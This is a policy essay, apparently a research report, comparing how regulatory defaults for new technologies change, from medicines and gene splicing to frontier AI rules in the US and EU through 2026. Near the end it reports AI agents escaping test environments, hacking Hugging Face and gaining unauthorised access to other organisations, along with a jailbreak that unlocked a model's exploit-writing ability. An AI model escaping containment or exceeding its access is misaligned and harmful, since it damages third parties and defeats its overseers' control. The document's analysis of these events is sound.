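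The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on the market. Regulators more often exempt existing products, as they did with tobacco and foreign-made drones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* notes that exempted companies then gain an advantage over newcomers and lobby to keep it. Under the 1962 law, expert panels reviewed the drugs that the FDA had let onto the market after checking only their safety. The panels rated only 12% of them effective for every claim, and the FDA eventually judged about a third ineffective. The agency had still not quite finished the work in 1984. A legislature can extend a new requirement to existing products, but enforcing it may take decades.

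Thalidomide also comes closest to the shared disaster that would test for lock-in. Companies sold it in more than 40 countries with different rules. Britain and West Germany did not require safety approval when the drug went on sale. In 1965, the European Economic Community told its members to require authorization for new medicines, and Britain passed a licensing law in 1968. West Germany did not bring in full approval until 1978. The lenient countries and the stricter United States all ended up requiring evidence of safety and efficacy before sale. This is good evidence against lock-in, though West Germany's delay of well over a decade shows how slowly laws can converge.

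### Agency threats and medical software

An agency that isn't ready to write rules can still influence companies through speeches and warning letters, without committing itself to a rule. Wu (2011) argues in *Agency Threats* that this is sometimes better than issuing a formal rule or doing nothing. When an industry is changing fast, a formal rule may rest on poor information and stay in force for years, while doing nothing gives up any public influence during a formative period. Wu thinks informal warnings are much harder to justify once an industry has settled down.

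One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell listed four "Internet Freedoms" that he expected internet providers to respect. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

Brito (2014) replies in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that agencies have more than two alternatives to threats. An agency that lacks facts can open a public inquiry, as the FCC did three years after Powell's speech. Brito worries mainly about accountability, because companies often give in to a threat without any court deciding whether the agency had the power to make it.

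*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) raises the objection more relevant to lock-in, arguing that a cautious first response can "calcify" into a weak default that lasts until a tragedy or another shock. Wu wants agencies to stop relying on threats once an industry matures, but the threats themselves don't require agencies to do so. Cortez contrasts the FDA, which relied on informal policy for medical software for decades, with the FCC, which soon turned its threats into binding rules.

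The FDA gained its main powers over medical devices in 1976, just before personal computers became popular. In a 1987 draft policy, revised in 1989, it said that some stand-alone medical software counted as a device, but that it would mostly leave alone programs whose advice a competent professional would check before it affected a patient. The draft predated the World Wide Web and was never made final, but it remained the FDA's main statement on such software until the agency withdrew it in 2005.

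Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, traces the problem to the decision to treat software as a device at all. He quotes Vincent Brannigan, a professor who told a House subcommittee in 1986 that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan". Kim also thinks the Therac-25 accidents should have led to much stricter testing. Between 1985 and 1987, this computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal, partly because its maker had reused software from an earlier model. The FDA published its first draft policy on software eight months after the last overdose. Even these deaths did not lead to a comprehensive binding rule for medical software, although rules the FDA adopted in 1996 require device makers to validate their software.

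Events since 2014 support Cortez in one respect. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including some programs that advise doctors, which turned part of an informal policy of leaving software alone into law. But the default kept changing. In 2022, the FDA issued guidance interpreting the exclusion narrowly, which brought more programs back under its control. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* complains that the agency kept redrawing this boundary until January 2026.

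The strongest sign of lock-in comes from the 1976 statute, not the informal policy. Cortez's later article, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes the agency's attempts to review software companies instead of each product, and to move scrutiny from before sale to after it. The FDA ended its main pilot in 2022 and concluded that it could not adopt such a system under the rules it had inherited and would need new legislation.

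Kim counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has let onto the market under those rules, with annual approvals rising from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. About 96% went through clearance, which is based on a comparison with an older product. Kim argues that this comparison makes little sense for a model that learns from data. Clearance still requires the FDA's permission, so his complaint is about how strict the review is. The FDA is considering changes, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (Goryachev 2026, *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance*).

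The other half of Cortez's comparison has held up less well. Courts and later commissioners repeatedly undid the FCC's binding network neutrality rules, most recently for lack of statutory authority, so those rules proved less durable than the FDA's draft. Moving quickly from a threat to a binding rule, as Cortez advises, helps only if the agency has the legal power to make that rule.

It is also hard to know whether the FDA's informality caused its later leniency. The agency had few software experts, and that shortage could have kept oversight weak whatever the first policy said. Europe also began leniently, letting many makers of stand-alone diagnostic software certify it themselves, but it later tightened its rules. Since 2021, European law has put most such software in categories that need an outside body's certificate, with a transition for some older products until the end of 2028.

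### Gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms and copies it inside a living cell, often a bacterium. When Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a practical method in 1973, no law required scientists to ask permission to use it. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions.

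The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one built for dangerous germs. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers had to submit their plans to their institution and the NIH for review.

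These rules applied to work at institutions that took NIH money, and companies had no legal duty to follow them. The permit requirement was therefore a condition of funding, like the old ban on commercial traffic over the National Science Foundation's network. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered industry too, but none passed.

In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic, even with foreign genes added. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By the early 1980s, most experiments no longer needed NIH approval.

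Gene splicing is a clear case of strict first rules that did not last. It also shows Wu's preferred kind of flexibility working well, because the NIH could revise its guidelines without waiting for Congress. Medical software may have turned out differently because nobody had as strong a reason to make the FDA revisit its draft. In gene splicing, thousands of scientists found the containment rules a nuisance and had the expertise to challenge them, and a standing NIH committee met regularly to consider changes.

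One local rule did last. Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments in 1976, passed its own ordinance in 1977, and still requires permits for this work. The city has become one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the permits evidently did not drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies under almost any rules.

The moratorium is a poor model for technologies that develop in a different setting. *Exploring Known Unknowns* points out that the threat of legal liability and legislation made self-regulation attractive to the scientists, a small academic group with little commercial money at stake. The discussions at Asilomar also left out biological weapons, although the Soviet Union later used the same techniques in its weapons programme. The reassuring evidence of the late 1970s concerned laboratory accidents and had little bearing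 on deliberate misuse.

Loosening the laboratory rules also did not exempt the resulting medicines from FDA approval. In 1982 the agency approved human insulin made by gene splicing. *Regulatory Capacity* finds that newer gene therapies fit readily into the agency's existing process for experimental drugs. How a technology is regulated can depend more on what people use it for than on how they make it.

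### Estimates of regulatory lag

*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* tries to estimate how long governments take to respond to new technology. It defines lag as the time between a technology becoming feasible and regulators reacting to it, and delay as the time a feasible technology waits for permission. Starting with permissive rules produces lag, whereas requiring a permit produces delay. The notes put the lag at more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking.

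These figures depend heavily on the starting date. The estimate for self-driving cars dates from 2013, so its starting date must be 2007 or earlier. Google revealed its project in 2010, and California passed its law only two years later. The estimate for hacking starts in the 1960s, with people who tricked the telephone system into giving them free calls, and runs past the first federal computer-crime laws of the 1980s to the period of serious enforcement.

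High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, shows why the type of response also matters. According to the notes, it became possible in 1998 and grew quickly from 2005. American share prices briefly collapsed on May 6, 2010, and 35 days later the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that would pause trading in a stock whose price moved too fast. The rules made regulation stricter but didn't change the default. The notes predicted that London's resistance would help hold off significant regulation for years. The European Union has nevertheless required high-frequency trading firms to get authorization since January 2018, about 20 years after the practice became possible.

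Older technologies took about as long to require permits. Robert Fulton's steamboat began commercial service in 1807, but Congress did not require inspection and a licence until 1838, about ten weeks after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed around 150 people. The first inspectors had only vague standards. Congress wrote detailed ones 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* in 1852, and set up a central inspection service in 1871. In aviation, 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for that law because they thought the public would not fly without it.

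Strict first rules can also last for decades. From 1865, Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead. Parliament wrote these rules for heavy steam engines, but they also applied to the much lighter motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896.

### Seven technologies compared

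The table measures time from 1946 for nuclear power, 1906 for medicines, 1973 for gene splicing, 1987 for medical software, 2007 for paid drone flights and 2010 for autonomous vehicles. Different start dates would change some of the figures considerably.

| Technology | Starting status | Years to first change of default | Stringency | Authority | Main causes of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services | Permitted | No change in about 30 years | Rose slowly | Moved towards consumer regulators, states and courts | Visible harms and lawsuits |
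| Paid drone flights in sight (US) | Permission required | 9, to a general rule for certified pilots | Mostly fell | Unchanged | Growth and business demand |
| Autonomous vehicles | Probably permitted | 2 in California, 15 in Texas, no change in Arizona | Rose | Moved towards state motor vehicle departments | Anticipation in California, commercial growth in Texas |
| Nuclear power (US) | Private reactors banned | 8, to a licence requirement | Rose from about 1970, recently falling | A separate safety regulator since 1975 | Foreign competition and company demand, later a lawsuit and an accident |
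| Medicines (US) | Permitted | 32 to safety review, 56 to required approval | Rose | FDA and its predecessor | Two disasters, each with a bill waiting |
| Medical software (US) | Permission required on paper, often not enforced | 29, when Congress exempted some software | Low, with reversals | Unchanged | Growth and pressure for clearer exemptions |
| Gene splicing (US) | Permitted | 3, to approval for funded research | Rose sharply, then fell | NIH, then mostly local committees | Scientists' warnings, then evidence of low risk |

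The default changed at least partly, or in some places, for six of the seven technologies. Even if the seven had been picked at random, six out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. The table therefore shows that first defaults can change, but not how often they do.

The internet's legal default may not have changed yet. In 1936, 30 years after the first general federal law on medicines, they too were still permitted by default, and a bill to change that was stuck in Congress.

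Rules for medicines and vehicles in two states moved towards permits, while those for paid drone flights and some medical software moved away from them, and those for gene splicing did both within a decade. Regulation can therefore loosen as well as tighten, and a permissive start can end.

The two quickest moves to permits, for gene splicing and for autonomous vehicles in California, came before anyone had a commercial product to protect. Permits can also come later, as they did for medicines and for autonomous vehicles in Texas. But it took two disasters for Congress to move from regulating the labels on medicines to requiring approval, and Texas required little of companies that were already operating. Acting early therefore seems to make a demanding permit easier to introduce, although two quick cases are too few to establish a rule.

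Disasters mattered most when legislators were already considering a bill, as in 1938 and 1962. The Therac-25 overdoses and the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona changed the law much less. *The Old AI*, an essay on early electricity, warns that accidents create openings for private interests as well as for people concerned with public safety.

Stringency changed for all seven technologies, including internet services, where the default never changed. Stringency could also change much faster. It changed within weeks for share trading and steamboats, while most changes of default took years or decades.

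## Frontier AI in the United States: what happened to the permissive default

American rules for frontier AI have also changed more than the permissive default. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it did not have to notify any agency beforehand or get approval to train the model or put it online. Four years later, a developer can still release a new model without a permit. The main exception lasted 18 days in June 2026 and applied to two models from one company.

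### Reporting duties and a vetoed bill

President Biden's order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created the first federal requirement aimed at the largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results, but they could release the model without waiting for a reply. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

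President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, because he wanted lighter regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Neither signing nor revoking the order required a vote in Congress.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill was closer to self-certification than to a permit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

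Newsom then requested the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and a year to the day after the veto he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but it omits the vetoed bill's duty to hold back dangerous models. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. Legislators had voted to prohibit releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after they agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York act takes effect in January 2027.

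Both laws ended up milder than the original bills, like many of the tax measures in Freitas-Groff's data. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that Illinois legislators passed a frontier law in 2026 that, unlike the other two, requires outside audits. A company that fails an audit has a legal problem, but it doesn't need the auditor's consent before a release.

The federal government meanwhile tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI rules, as Thierer had recommended, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states that kept burdensome ones. The department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic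 discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The frontier laws stayed in place because an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

### Mythos and the June order

As late as March 2026, the White House was telling Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports this position and calls what followed a "pivot".

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and withheld it from general release, though no law required this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in policy to this announcement. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI, Trump administration officials began to plan for them. A demonstration of what a model could do was enough to prompt this change, much as scientists' warnings were enough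 for gene splicing, whereas drug approval took a disaster.

Google, Microsoft and several other companies agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in 2024. Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the order Trump signed on June 2 ruled that out.

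The signed order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a procedure, based on cyber capabilities, that developers have no legal duty to follow. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

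The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Skadden treats this as a notable limit in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so it falls short of a promise not to require permits.

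A voluntary system can make a compulsory one easier to introduce later. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but building "significant institutional architecture", including the classified tests and the review window. Once the NSA has trained reviewers and companies have learned to submit models, the set-up costs that Pierson describes would be a weaker obstacle to a compulsory version.

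### The export letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the trouble began when an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. The jailbreak reportedly gave users access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic responded that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

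Commerce used a device called an "is informed" letter, which works as follows:

1. American export rules list the goods, software and technology that need a licence for particular destinations. The administration had abandoned the one category written for the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training.
2. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can nevertheless write privately to a single company and inform it that certain transactions now need a licence, because of a risk that the wrong people will get or misuse the item.
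3. The requirement binds the company at once. The bureau doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments.
4. The company can apply for a licence, but it may not go ahead with the transaction until it has one.
5. The bureau can later exempt particular customers or withdraw the requirement.

If the bureau does nothing at the fourth step, the export stays illegal, so this is a permit requirement under the test in the first section.

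The letter's export control covered foreign users anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents. It did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone worldwide.

On June 26 a second letter from the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. On June 30 the department withdrew the licence requirement altogether.

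Mayer Brown also reports that on June 26 another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company had shown the government the models before launch, and it called this a "short-term step". It had not received an export letter, but it had just seen a competitor lose its leading products for two weeks. Wu would call this the effect of an agency threat, whether or not officials meant it as one. It is hard to say how voluntary the June 2 framework was in those weeks.

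### Does export law reach a model that stays on American servers?

The case for applying export law would have been much stronger if Anthropic had sent a foreign customer the weights of Mythos, because anyone who has a model's weights and design can run it. Customers of a hosted model get neither. They send a prompt over the internet and receive an answer, while the model stays on the provider's servers.

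For years the government's own advice supported the view that this is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, provided the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill is evidence that the bureau did not already have that power, although legislators sometimes write laws to remove doubt.

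Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that nothing a Fable user sees counts as a release. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

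The government's best argument is based on distillation. Someone can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, giving someone access to the model looks more like transferring technology.

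Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude giving object code to a foreigner in the United States from the definition of a deemed export. It is difficult to see why the same rules should treat distillation more strictly. Distillation may be much easier, and the harm from a successful copy may be much greater, but those differences are reasons to write a new rule.

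The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the question of whether the company had released the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to make.

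The letter's stated grounds were also an awkward fit. One was a broad power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

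On the rules as they stood in June, the critics have the stronger case. A court might still not have stopped the department, because Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the letter went beyond the statute. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which removed most of the urgency.

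The episode is a good example of conversion, and export law gives officials the wide discretion that Mahoney and Thelen associate with it. Commerce acted quickly and did not need Congress or a new regulation. This is strong evidence that a permissive start doesn't leave a government powerless. The episode is much weaker evidence that the United States could run a lasting permit system without new legislation, because the power Commerce used was blunt, secret and legally doubtful.

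### A framework few people could read

In early July the administration was still negotiating release standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) summarized in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On August 3 an official said that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details about its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration had still not released the framework on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

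Groups on the left and right had by then asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret helped the large companies that had read it. Developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. They may need the details most, because if a problem appears after release, they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, while a company can switch off a hosted model.

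Secrecy also makes it harder to see what the default is. A framework might let companies release models whenever they like, or it might impose consequences for refusing a review, such as the loss of government contracts. The June order guarantees neither. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since publishing them could show attackers what to look for, but that doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too.

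### Bills, drafts and an outline

One bill, which has not become law, would clearly reverse the default. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy and a ban on deploying an advanced AI system until it met the bill's safety criteria. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the tests would include trying to provoke the system into failing and letting outside evaluators examine it. The bill's stated purpose, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is partly to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The bill would therefore require permission first and use the test results to help decide the permanent rules, rather than wait for evidence before acting.

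The proposals that attracted more attention in 2026 leave the default alone or are unclear about it. None had become law by December 5.

| Proposal | What existed | Would a developer have to wait for approval? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | No | Would block laws aimed at developing models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July, revised in November | No, but officials could suspend a dangerous model (July text) | Would block new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports (July text) |
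| Senate negotiators' proposal | Terms reported in September, no text published | Unclear, but officials could block a release | Would override them |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November | Not as described, but officials could stop a dangerous model | Would let states go further |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft two days after Trump's order. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside organisation to check it. The models themselves would not need a licence. A developer would publish its risk assessment before or at release, so officials would have no waiting period in which to object.

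IAPP notes that most of the federal draft's duties come from state laws, but its maximum fines are much larger, at $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while the state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also points to the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

Critics objected mainly to the draft's preemption of state laws. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but he thinks its sweeping preemption makes it worse than nothing as written. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper notes that the draft's framework and audit duties would expire after three years, along with the preemption.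 Until then, states could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws, but they could not require a permit specifically for developing a model.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties in three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model when deploying it and report serious incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an outside organisation to assess their safety continuously. Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense because a laboratory can train a very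 powerful model long before it sells much.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, a power that the June draft's summary does not mention. A single incident would count as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion of damage, provided the model contributed in one of several listed ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the suspension.

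The emergency power differs from a permit in who bears the burden of proof. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a developer to meet the safety criteria before deployment, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a release would go ahead unless officials showed that the model was dangerous. But the emergency power also covers models that a company uses only internally, such as an unreleased Mythos, which a permit for public releases would not have covered.

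The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed the bill earlier, the commerce secretary might have had to defend the Fable shutoff at a hearing. But officials could still have argued that their concern was foreign military intelligence, not catastrophic risk. The bill might therefore narrow the use of export law without ending it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

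In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

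This proposal would change the default only if developers had to wait for officials to finish testing before releasing a model. If developers could release a model unless officials objected in time, the rule would be like the one for infant formula. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, a requirement that could take either form.

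The most recent and least developed proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline on November 19. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and add emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as forthcoming, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on its text. Jacobs justified the proposal by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. She called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules.

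These proposals overlap a good deal on what large developers should do, but they differ sharply over preempting state law. The 2017 vehicle bills also combined new federal rules with preemption, and they failed. Under the veto model, Congress could leave the law unchanged even if majorities in both chambers wanted stricter federal rules, because each side might prefer no federal act to one that settled preemption the other side's way. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

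### The four questions

The table leaves out proposals and covers only measures that took effect or that a legislature passed.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Effect on the default | What else it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | None | Added a duty to report training and tests |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | None | Would have made developers hold back models they judged too dangerous |
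| SB 53, California | In force | None | Added published frameworks and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, in force from January 2027 | None | Adds similar duties |
| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | In force | None | Set the Justice Department against state rules |
| Trump's order on frontier models, June 2026 | In force | None on paper | Added a voluntary review before release |
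| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Required permission for foreign access to two models | Led Anthropic to shut off everyone |

The rules became stricter mostly through state law, since the main federal duty ended with the order that created it. Authority is more scattered than in 2022. California and New York have given state offices a role, the NSA decides which models count as covered under the June order, and the Commerce Department has shown it is willing to use export law. No agency has a general statutory power to approve models.

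Each change had a different cause. A new president ended the 2023 reporting duty. California passed a law after a veto, an expert report and a year of negotiation. Mythos changed federal policy in less than two months, and a single reported jailbreak led to the export letter. These responses were faster than those in the other histories, but the fastest came from the executive branch and have been the easiest to undo.

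The permissive default has survived for four years, which is too short a time to show much about lock-in. Its beneficiaries seem to defend it, as Callander's theory would predict. Pillsbury says the White House reportedly edited the June order to meet industry concerns, and Linklaters found the final text friendlier to industry than earlier leaked drafts. But Trump and many legislators also opposed heavy AI regulation for their own reasons, and might have done so even if the industry had been poor. Lock-in would be more plausible if most of Congress wanted to require permits and still couldn't, but most of the leading proposals in 2026 didn't include a permit requirement.

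## Frontier AI in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

In late 2023, a company needed government clearance to open a chatbot to the public in China, but not in France or the United Kingdom. This difference makes a useful test of lock-in, but three years is a short time for the rules to converge, and these places also differ in many other ways, especially in how they treat speech.

### European duties for models

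The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators could add such rules after ChatGPT's release because they had not yet passed the bill, much as Congress added a safety review to a stalled drug bill in 1938.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025 and depend mainly on how much computing a developer used for training. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

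The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control as examples of such large-scale harm. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needed twelve days to reach the threshold in Biden's 2023 order would pass the European one in about 28 hours.

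A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. In the notice, it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can adjust the threshold without a full new law, which should keep the threshold from becoming outdated as quickly as a fixed computing limit would as chips get cheaper.

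None of this makes a developer wait for approval. If officials do nothing after a notification, the release goes ahead, so the act still permits models by default. In this respect it is looser than the American rule for infant formula, which makes companies wait 90 days.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the model duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a Commission spokesman saying in September that the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Officials can therefore stop a model after release, but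 it stays available unless they act.

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the office sent requests to more than 30 companies on September 1, so there may have been more than one batch.

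The first serious test came during the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's case from a company blog post. Gao (2026) reports his complaint in *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage*, a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai.

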